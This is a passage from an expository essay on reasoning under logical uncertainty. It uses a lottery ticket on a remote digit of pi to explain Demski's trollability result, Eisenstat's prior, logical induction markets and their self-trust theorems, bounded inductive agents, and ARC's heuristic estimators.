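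The same problem arises if she starts several computations and notices only the successes. Suppose she searches for factors of b and c side by side and stops both searches as soon as one succeeds. This procedure always ends with a proof that b is composite or a proof that c is, so it works like the prover. If it finds a factor of b and she conditionalises only on the theorem that b is composite, she will overpay for the ticket on a, even though nobody is trying to mislead her. She has actually learned that the search found a factor of b first, and to interpret that she needs some idea of how quickly each search would have succeeded.

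### Moving a credence up and down with true theorems

How badly can a chosen order of proofs mislead someone? The researcher Abram Demski showed, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, that for a broad class of reasoners there is no limit. The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns the sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and makes four assumptions:

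1. A program can compute the reasoner's credence in every sentence.
2. The credences obey the probability axioms as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
3. No theorem has credence 0.
4. On seeing a proof, the reasoner conditionalises on the theorem.

Let x be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The first step is to find a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, then every sentence that the axioms refute would have a probability below 1/2 given x, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by computing the reasoner's credences given x, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

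The second step is to show the reasoner a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one. The proof rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the weight on x, and leaves the weight on "not x" unchanged. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. For example, a credence of 1/2 in x drops to 1/3 if t has a probability of exactly 1/2 given x. The updated credences still meet the assumptions, so repeating the trick with a new theorem brings the credence to 1/5 or less, then 1/9 or less, and so on. The same procedure with "not x" in place of x raises the credence in x.

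Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The Axiom of Choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute x, the credence can swing back and forth forever. Even if the axioms do settle x, a reasoner who hasn't seen the proof can be misled. Suppose the digit on the ticket is 3, and the buyer has credences of this kind in all the sentences of arithmetic. Her odds on a 7 start at 1 to 9. Ten well-chosen theorems of the form "if the digit is not 7, then t" will raise them to at least 1,024 to 9, which is a credence above 0.99, and she will buy a worthless ticket.

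She doesn't expect the drift. When her credence in x is 1/2, she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that "x implies t" is true, which would lower her credence in x to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that it is false, which would make x certain. Her expected credence is therefore still 1/2, as it should be. But whoever is choosing the proofs picked t because it was a theorem, so "x implies t" could not have turned out false. Like the buyer who hears from the prover, she mistakenly treats a selected theorem as the answer to a question that might have gone either way.

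Demski's main version uses reasoners who conditionalise on "t is provable" instead of on t, and the result is nearly the same. This is less surprising given that Demski later acknowledged, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, that "t is provable" is not the same as "I will have a proof of t". Neither statement explains why this proof turned up instead of another. When Demski presented the result, somebody suggested that the reasoner should model the source's strategy, as one would model the strategy of a person who picks which coloured balls to show. Demski agreed but had not found a good way to do it. A weaker hope was that misleading a reasoner might require more computing power than the reasoner has, but Demski thought this was unlikely to be provable.

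### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way round the result. Eisenstat keeps conditionalisation and computable credences but builds a simple model of the source into the prior.

A probability distribution μ gives every sentence some chance of selection. The reasoner imagines that nature announces sentences one after another, drawing each at random from μ and skipping any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. The reasoner's credence in x is the probability that x will appear in this endless list. When the reasoner sees a proof of t at step n, it conditionalises on "the nth announcement was t".

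As long as the announcements so far leave x open, the next one could be x, so the credence in x can't fall below μ(x). The next one could also be "not x", so the credence can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). If both sentences have a μ of 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 no matter how many proofs anyone finds in the meantime. A proof of "x implies t" still counts against x, because an announcement of "not t" before x would now rule x out.

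Eisenstat also proved that every credence converges. For any sentence x, there is a large finite set of sentences such that nature will almost certainly announce x or "not x" before it announces any undecided sentence outside the set. The sentences in the set have only finitely many logical relations to one another, so the reasoner eventually stops learning new ones, and later theorems barely affect the credence in x. The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees all of them, the limiting credences are fully consistent with logic.

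The guarantee is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that the values of μ can't total more than 1. No more than 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or higher, so the guarantee allows credences below 1% for all the others. There are infinitely many sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7", and it seems arbitrary to protect only a few of them.

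The reasoner also never learns that its source is selective. After a thousand theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next announcement to be a random draw from μ. It conditionalises on reports, but it uses a fixed and possibly false theory of how they arise. It never expects free theorems to do harm, but someone who knows how the source chooses them may expect harm.

Another drawback is that the reasoner must be certain of every propositional tautology, however long. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that people are plainly unsure about large logic puzzles of this sort. It sketches a richer prior that replaces the fixed consistency check with a growing pool of small programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences. The prior drops any program that rejects the theorems seen so far, so it should gradually learn which patterns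 hold. The sketch does not solve the problem of "no answer yet". These priors are computable because x or "not x" is almost sure to appear within a known time. A mathematician may reasonably think that neither will appear for an astronomically long time, but these priors have trouble representing that opinion.

### Adding the search to the earlier models

Personal possibility is the easiest of the earlier models to repair. The four rows of the prime-number table can serve as the buyer's worlds, and each report rules out two of them. Pettigrew's rule for changing credences already requires that the possible findings be groups of worlds that don't overlap. "b is composite" and "c is composite" overlap unless each world also includes the report. For an open-ended search, the buyer can add worlds where the program has found nothing by a certain time.

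The same addition works for impossible worlds if refuted worlds lose their weight. Each description then has to include what the search will show, which may be "no answer yet". The addition doesn't help Skipper and Bjerring's model, where refuted worlds keep their weight.

In a local algebra, the set P must include sentences such as "the program finds a factor of b first", and their conjunctions with the statements at issue. If a known deterministic program does the search, its state after a fixed number of steps is a fact of arithmetic. Running the program proves that fact, so Gaifman's update rule can treat "nothing found after a billion steps" like any other new theorem. If a person chooses the proofs, the choice is an ordinary observation, which the reasoner has to conditionalise on separately. Demski's theorem doesn't apply directly, because P is finite and the theorem requires credences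 in every sentence of arithmetic. But each new "x implies t" may add a new t to P, and if the reasoner keeps giving t a low probability given x, her credence in x will keep falling.

All these repairs need probabilities for how the source behaves, and none of the models supplies them. Grünwald and Halpern add that people often can't list the possible reports until they have heard one. Their example is a lost soldier whose headquarters radios that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a certain part of it. She could hardly have anticipated that message, let alone everything else headquarters might have said. A mathematician who reads an unexpected lemma is in a similar position.

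In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski concludes that such a list may not be necessary. A reasoner can satisfy reflection by being willing to adopt her later credences if she learned what they were, even if she can't say now how she would respond to each proof. If she could predict every response, reflection would require her present conditional credences to match them. But working out the right response to a proof may take computation she hasn't done yet. So if the way she will form her later credences is trustworthy, she can trust it without having a prior over everything someone might show her.

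## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The buyer can rely on her later credences without a prior over every possible proof, but only if she has a good way of forming those credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for this. The algorithm gives every mathematical statement a price, like a share in a stock market, and revises the prices over time. The only condition on the prices is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

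This resembles the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms, except that the traders have limited computing time.

### A market in mathematical statements

In logical induction, a slow but reliable theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters, where a "day" is one step of the process. Each day, another program publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.1, anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. The buyer of the digit ticket can treat the price of a statement as her credence in it.

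A trader is a program that places orders each day and can base them on all prices up to and including that day's. It can sell shares it doesn't own, but then owes $1 for each share whose statement turns out to be true. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as 1,000n², rather than exponential, such as 2ⁿ.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in Goldbach's conjecture. These orders cost $2.47 overall. The trader's holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains either way.

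On most days, the prover hasn't proved or disproved many of the statements a trader holds. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings under every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

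For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys a share every day risks 50 cents a day until the prover publishes the theorem, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. The trader can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount, so these prices don't form a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that the prover will never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but don't prove or refute either A or B on its own. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the prover has published "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

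### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for computing one. Each day it does the following:

1. It adds one more efficient trader to a list that will eventually include them all. To make this list, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cancels the orders of any program that runs over its limit.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any orders that might lose more than the budget. Since no single budget suits every trader, it runs separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
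3. It combines all the orders into one, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

Suppose we raise the price of everything the combined trader buys and lower the price of everything it sells. If its orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices, called a fixed point, unchanged. At those prices the combined trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, and it can't profit from either. The algorithm finds prices close enough to a fixed point to keep the day's gain below the limit.

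Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited profits on a fixed budget. The combined trader would get a fixed share of those profits and lose at most $2 on the other copies, so it would make unlimited profits too. Since it doesn't, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The price of a statement combines the traders' different opinions. Suppose that at price p, one trader orders 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/2, while another orders 0.1 − p shares and has weight 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel when p is about 0.23, which is closer to 0.3 because the first trader has twice the weight. If the first trader later loses most of its budget, the algorithm cuts its orders and the price moves towards 0.1.

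The requirement that orders vary continuously with price also deals with paradoxes such as the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which its orders were zero. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, they must be zero at some price in between.

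### Why a remote digit of pi gets a price of 0.1

Most results about logical inductors concern sequences of statements that an efficient program can write out, one for each day. In Garrabrant and colleagues' main example, the statement for day n is that the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is 7, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual form, Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2) and Ack(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, and Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

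The statement is short, so a trader can write it down easily, but computing the digit takes much longer than any polynomial in n. Statements about successive digits of pi wouldn't be a good example, because a trader can compute the nth digit in polynomial time and bet on the answer.

Suppose the price of each day's new statement kept falling to 7 cents, about the credence that Shanks's digits would have suggested to De Morgan. A trader could buy shares at that price, holding at most one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. Before each purchase, it would quickly check whether the prover had settled the last share. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, every thousand shares cost it $70 and pay about $100. The trader might wait an astronomically long time between purchases, but its profits would still grow without limit because the criterion sets no deadline.

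No logical inductor can have such prices. If they kept rising to 13 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The price of the day's new statement therefore approaches 0.1, meaning that for any margin, however small, the price stays within that margin of 0.1 from some day on. Each statement's price later moves to 0 or 1, as the prover settles it.

This argument assumes that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even if the rule uses past prices. Nobody has proved this for pi. A proof that pi is normal wouldn't be enough, because the Ackermann positions are so sparse that their digits don't affect the long-run frequencies. If an efficient rule could pick out positions where 7s were more common, traders would use it and the prices would reflect it.

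Similar arguments establish the basic constraints that the buyer's credences need to satisfy. If the prices of the ten possible digits kept adding up to 95 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and be sure to collect $1, so the total approaches $1. The prices of "the digit is 7" and "the program will output 7" also approach each other, because the two statements can be proved equivalent from the axioms. So her credence that the digit is 7 can't stay at 0.1 while her credence that the program will output 7 stays at 0.02.

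### Why prices don't drift in a foreseeable direction

Logical inductors also assign prices to statements about their own future prices, because the program that computes the prices is a mathematical object. We can calculate an expectation for any quantity X between 0 and 1, including a future price, from the prices of statements such as "X is greater than 0.3".

Let "now" be day n and "later" be day f(n), which might be day 2n or day 10ⁿ. Let φ be the nth statement in an efficiently generated sequence, and X the nth quantity in another. A ≈ B means that the difference between A and B approaches 0 as n grows, and A ≳ B means that any amount by which A falls short of B approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about self-trust.

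The expectation of a quantity now equals the expectation now of its later expectation:

E_now(X) ≈ E_now(E_later(X)).

Applied to statements, this gives the martingale property:

P_now(φ) ≈ E_now(P_later(φ)).

The third theorem is about plans that depend on later prices. Let w be a number from 0 to 1 that varies continuously with the prices up to the later day, such as the fraction of a ticket that the buyer will buy then. Then

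E_now(X × w) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) × w).

For the fourth, let T be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Let b be 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rise steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Then

E_now(T × b) ≳ p × E_now(b).

Roughly, the current price of φ, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least p. This is an approximate form of the total trust that Dorst and colleagues require.

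Suppose the martingale property kept failing, with φ priced at 10 cents and its expected later price at 30 cents. A trader could then use almost the same trick as the three deals that exploited a buyer who expected to change her mind. It would buy a share in φ now, sell for 30 cents a contract that pays whatever φ costs later, and keep the 20-cent difference. The trader could repeat this without limit, so the gap has to close.

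The published proof is less direct. By the later day, the later price is known, so the two sides of each formula nearly agree. Garrabrant and colleagues then use a result they call preemptive learning. If, for every n, the price of φ reaches at least p at some point after day n, then for all large enough n it is already close to p or higher on day n. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell later at the high one.

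The third theorem rules out the drifting bettor, whose credence in H moves overnight from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 regardless of whether H is true. If a market behaved like this for a long sequence of statements, today's prices would imply that half of the statements whose price was about to rise to 0.9 were true, whereas the theorem requires about nine in ten.

### What the buyer gains by waiting

These theorems imply an approximate version of Good's theorem for the digit ticket. Let Dₙ be the statement that the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is 7, so D₁₅ is the statement on the buyer's ticket. Suppose that for each n, a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if Dₙ is true, and that the buyer uses the market's prices as her credences.

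She can decline a ticket, buy it now, or wait until day f(n) and buy it only if its price then makes it worth more than $2. With a threshold of 0.2, the fraction she buys after waiting is b. A whole ticket earns 10T − 2 dollars, so her expected profit from waiting is

Wait = 10 × E_now(T × b) − 2 × E_now(b).

By the fourth theorem, E_now(T × b) is at least 0.2 × E_now(b), apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. The right side is then at least 2 × E_now(b) − 2 × E_now(b), so

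Wait ≳ 0.

Waiting is therefore at least about as good as declining. If she buys now, her expected profit is 10 × P_now(Dₙ) − 2. The two plans differ only in the fraction 1 − b, which she buys now but wouldn't buy later:

Wait − Buy = 2 × E_now(1 − b) − 10 × E_now(T × (1 − b)).

By the third theorem, we can replace T in the last term with the later price. The fraction 1 − b is above 0 only when that price is below 0.2 + δ, so the difference is at least −10δ, again with a vanishing error. Since δ also shrinks to 0,

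Wait ≳ the larger of Buy and 0.

So the buyer shouldn't expect to lose anything by waiting for free, up to an error that vanishes as the days go on.

How much she gains depends on how long she waits. Suppose later is day 10ⁿ. By then, traders have enough time to compute the digit, so the price has to be close to 1 if the digit is 7 and close to 0 if it isn't. Today's prices also come to reflect this, and b is nearly equal to T. Her expected profit from waiting is then about 8 × P_now(Dₙ), which approaches 80 cents if these digits are as unpredictable as the Ackermann ones. On day 2n, however, efficient traders still can't predict the digit, so the price is still near 0.1. If she waits only until then, she buys nothing and gains nothing from waiting.

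### Prices that change without conditionalisation

Unlike the reasoners in most of the earlier models, a logical inductor needn't conditionalise when it sees a proof. Each new theorem the prover publishes rules out some ways of labelling statements true or false. This changes the value of the traders' holdings, and so the size of the orders they can place. The algorithm then searches for new prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent".

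We can still define conditional prices by the usual formula, but the result may be nonsense on a particular day. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the price of A given B is 12, which Garrabrant and colleagues cap at 1. They prove that the conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. But if the prover publishes B overnight, this result doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's price for A will equal today's price for A given B.

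This seems to be an advantage when somebody selects the theorems. The buyer in the earlier example always received a proof that b or c was composite, and her credence that a was prime rose too far when she conditionalised on the theorem alone. Suppose she faces a new set of three numbers every day, exactly one of them prime and all too large for an efficient trader to test. If the market kept pricing "a is prime" at 50 cents after each report, a trader could sell a share every time and pay out on only a third of them. So the price has to approach 1/3, as long as no efficient trader can do better. The market doesn't need a prior model of how the prover chooses its reports, because a record of past cases is enough.

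Demski's method of moving a credence up and down forever doesn't work on a logical inductor either. If the price of a statement kept swinging above 0.6 and below 0.4, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, without ever holding more than one share. Every price therefore converges. The criterion applies to any computable list of theorems, so prices converge even if a program picks each day's theorems after seeing the previous day's prices. But there is no limit on how far a price may swing before it settles.

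### What the theorems don't guarantee

The buyer's own ticket is number 15 in the series, and the theorems guarantee nothing about prices on day 15. If we change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. The price of D₁₅ on day 15 could likewise be 0.9, and she would then pay $2 for a ticket that is probably worthless.

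No program can calculate, in general, how quickly the errors shrink. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin, and name a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the statement were a theorem. We could use it to decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price ever falls outside the margin after the named day. The price of a non-theorem approaches something below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But Church and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every statement. Useful bounds might still exist for a narrower family of statements, such as those about the digits of pi.

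The criterion implies that the price of D₁₅ will eventually reach 0 or 1, but it implies little else about D₁₅ on its own. D₁₅ also belongs to many sequences, but each allows finitely many exceptions, and D₁₅ could be an exception in all of them. To use 0.1 for her own ticket, the buyer has to judge that the market has settled into the pattern by day 15. That judgement may be reasonable, but the theorems don't establish it.

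The self-trust theorem also needs the gradual threshold. Let S be the statement "the price of S on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Suppose someone plans to buy a share in S on that day at its market price, but only if it costs 50 cents or more. In exactly those cases S is false, so they lose at least 50 cents whenever they buy. No sensible reasoner should trust their later prices about S in this strict sense. In a logical inductor, the price of S on that day approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. A plan that starts buying gradually as the price rises above 50 cents is safe up to the usual vanishing error. The choice between a strict and a gradual threshold doesn't matter for the digit ticket, because its price after the run is close to 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.2.

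### When the choice affects what is priced

The buyer only needs probabilities for the digit, because the digit is the same whether or not she buys the ticket. In many other decisions, the reward depends on the choice, so she would have to compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't.

If she is a deterministic program, her choice is itself a mathematical fact. Suppose she won't buy, and the market prices "she buys" at close to 0. The conditional price for her profit, given that she buys, is then a ratio of two tiny numbers. It might imply that she would lose $2 when she would really gain $8. Traders can't correct the mistake with bets that are called off unless she buys, because she never does. The bad estimate therefore keeps her from buying.

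Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's Last Theorem to discuss the general problem of reasoning from a false mathematical statement. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician could sensibly have answered that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. The proof later showed that this supposition contradicts the axioms, so in classical logic every statement follows from it. A logical inductor may give sensible conditional prices before such a proof appears, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that it always does.

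Garrabrant and colleagues explain that there is also no obvious way to direct the algorithm towards a particular question, such as the buyer's digit. The algorithm is impractically slow, too, because it sets prices by going through possible price lists one by one and checking each against every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 statements, so this takes far more work than computing the quadrillionth digit of pi.

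The run is "free" only because the model leaves out the effort of all computation, including the much larger effort of setting prices. Logical induction therefore leaves open Savage's question about the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but has inspired methods that work in practice. They suggest trying a small collection of fast traders in a limited field and approximating the stable prices.

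### Agents that test promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended some of these ideas to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It has access to many efficient programs, called hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

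A bounded rational inductive agent satisfies two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions.

The agent receives rewards only for the options it takes, so it never has to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. Someone who kept declining good tickets because of a mistaken estimate would break the second requirement, since a hypothesis that recommended buying would predict a higher reward and she would have to try it. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent's choice, and the reward depends on that choice in a more complicated way.

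Suppose the seller offers a new digit ticket for every decision, and the buyer can first run the program for free. One hypothesis recommends running the program and buying only if the digit is 7, and it promises 79 cents. If a tenth of the digits are 7s whenever she tests this hypothesis, its recommendations earn about 80 cents on average, which is enough to meet the promised amount. Her estimates must therefore be at least 79 cents from some point on. Because her estimates can't exceed her rewards on average, she must earn at least that much in the long run.

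This is a more direct reason to use free computation than the self-trust theorems provide, because it concerns the money she actually makes, not what she expects to make. But it shares their main weakness, because the guarantee is about long-run averages and so doesn't rule out any decision about a single ticket.

### Judging a method by its average score

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) evaluates methods for answering a whole class of yes-or-no questions, because the best answer to a single question is the truth, and a program can print that in almost no time. A method gives each question a number between 0 and 1, which represents the odds at which someone would accept a bet on "yes".

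MacFie rates methods with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the number a method gives and the truth, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose each question is whether a particular remote digit of pi is 7, and the answer is yes for a tenth of them. A method that always answers 0.1 has an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Always answering 0.07 gives about 0.091, and a method that computes every digit scores 0. Among methods that run within a fixed time limit, the best has the lowest average score.

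Averaging the scores is essential, because someone who cared only about the worst case would answer 0.5 to every question unless they could solve them all exactly. In the worst case, an answer of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.81, while an answer of 0.5 gets 0.25.

In this model, additional computing resources play the role that new information plays in ordinary probability theory. A longer time limit still allows every method that the shorter one did, so free computation can't lower the best average score or the best average earnings. It can also raise earnings: the best policy for the $2 tickets is to decline them all when there isn't enough time to compute the digits, but with enough time, the best policy earns an average of 80 cents per ticket.

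This argument doesn't need the martingale property or reflection, but MacFie assumes that an analyst can compare all the methods and pick the best. MacFie doesn't address how a single method should update its answers as its resources grow. A buyer who doesn't know which method is best could choose a worse one when given more time. Logical inductors at least come with a procedure for setting prices.

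MacFie also considers a market in which a seller prices a class of questions and a buyer with limited computing time looks for bargains. An earlier result in complexity theory covers questions about whether a formula of propositional logic is true in at least one row of its truth table. If the seller has to calculate prices in polynomial time, buyers who also have polynomial time can repeatedly gain more than some fixed amount, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm avoids this because it may spend far longer setting prices than any trader spends on its orders. The buyer of a digit ticket has no such advantage in computing time over a seller with a similar computer.

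## Heuristic estimators: requiring that errors be unpredictable

Logical inductors and MacFie's methods are judged by how they do on many similar questions. But mathematicians often estimate a single quantity by giving a reason, short of a proof, why it should have roughly a certain value. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls such an algorithm a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression with a fixed value, along with a set of arguments about that value, and returns an estimate. Adding arguments to the set may change the estimate.

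Like a program that checks proofs, a heuristic estimator doesn't look for arguments of its own. But it always outputs a number, while a proof checker gives no verdict without a complete proof. For the digit ticket, the expression being estimated is 1 if the quadrillionth digit of pi is 7 and 0 otherwise. The estimate should be 0.1 at first, and 1 or 0 once the arguments include a record of the finished computation.

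### Assuming independence by default

If no argument so far connects two quantities X and Y, the estimator assumes that the average of X × Y equals the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. One of their examples is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

Suppose we want to know how many such pairs there are among the million numbers just above a billion. About one in 20.7 numbers of that size is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 429 (20.7²) would begin a pair, so we would expect about 2,330 pairs.

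Further arguments correct this figure. If x is a large prime, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This raises the estimate to 4,660. Also, x is not a multiple of 3, so the chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This lowers the estimate by a quarter, to about 3,490. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it to about 3,070.

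A single argument can also overturn an estimate completely. The presumption of independence gives the same estimate, 2,330, for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the right answer is 0 because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The original estimate does not allow for such discoveries.

As Christiano and colleagues point out, a logical inductor wouldn't change its price for a conjecture about twin primes just because somebody presented these arguments. It would come to rely on them only after similar arguments had predicted well. A heuristic estimator should take them into account at once. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

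- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate (linearity).
- If its arguments include a suitable version of a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0 (respect for proofs).
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
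- It presumes independence when no argument connects two quantities.

They could state the irrelevance and independence conditions only informally, and they knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. One simple candidate takes the midpoint of the bounds proved so far. Before the run, the buyer can prove only that "the digit is 7" has a value between 0 and 1, so the midpoint is 1/2. The same is true of the other nine digits, so her ten credences total 5 instead of 1.

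Even small logic circuits can be hard to estimate correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe one with three input bits and one output bit. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, the output is 1 with probability 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8 because two of the gates share an input and tend to agree. An argument can include a list of correlations for the estimator to track, but the best estimator of this kind that they found often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

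They did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can mislead by chance, as the prime light can.

### Estimating a later estimate

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their main example is the sum, Y, of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. With no arguments, the estimator assigns each digit 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimate is the correct sum, 78.

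Since G is a program, G(Y | Π) is also a fixed mathematical quantity, and G can estimate it. The first formal version of the principle is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This is the counterpart of the martingale property. For example, the estimate after the calculation for √101 will be 85.5 plus that digit. Before it has the calculation, an estimator should estimate the digit as 4.5 and its later estimate as 90, the same as its present estimate.

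The other version, error orthogonality, concerns the error that remains after all the arguments in Π. For any expressions X and Y, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Roughly, no estimate based on arguments in Π should help to predict the remaining error. Let X be the digit for √101, and let Π contain only its calculation. The remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, which have no known connection with X, so the estimate of the product is 0.

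Error orthogonality rules out some mistakes that iterated estimation allows. Suppose an estimator adjusts in the wrong direction after the calculation, so that its new estimate is 94.5 − X. The average is still 90, as iterated estimation requires. But the new estimate is too low when X is high, and the product's expected value is 16.5 instead of 0. This estimator resembles the drifting bettor, whose credence also has the right average but isn't properly connected to the truth.

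### What another argument is worth

We can apply both properties to the digit ticket. Let T be 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise, and let R be the estimate of T after the run, which will also be 1 or 0. The buyer will buy the ticket only if R is 1. Before the run, her estimated profit is

10 × G(T × R) − 2 × G(R).

Iterated estimation gives G(R) = 0.1. Error orthogonality gives G((T − R) × R) = 0, so G(T × R) = G(R × R). Since R is 1 or 0, R × R = R, and G(T × R) is also 0.1. Her estimated profit is therefore $1 minus 20 cents, or the usual 80 cents.

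Iterated estimation alone wouldn't give this result, because it doesn't determine G(T × R). If the estimator treated the digit and its own later estimate as independent, G(T × R) would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the free run would seem to cost her 10 cents. Error orthogonality overrides the presumption of independence, which is a poor default here.

The argument also works when R can be any number from 0 to 1. Let b be 1 if R is above 0.2, in which case she buys, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that G, given the new arguments, estimates b correctly. Error orthogonality then implies that

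G((10T − 2) × b) = G((10R − 2) × b).

The quantity on the right, (10R − 2) × b, is the larger of 10R − 2 and zero. If the present arguments include a proof of this, linearity and respect for proofs imply that its estimate is at least zero and at least G(10R − 2). By iterated estimation, G(10R − 2) is what she now expects to make by buying at once. So, by her present estimates, reading the arguments first is never worse.

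This is a version of Good's theorem for a single ticket, without the vanishing errors in the logical inductor's self-trust theorems, but it requires an estimator with all these properties, and Π must be a set she would read whatever it turned out to contain. Christiano and colleagues leave open the separate problem of a one-sided choice of arguments, such as what an estimator should do with an argument that adds up all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones.

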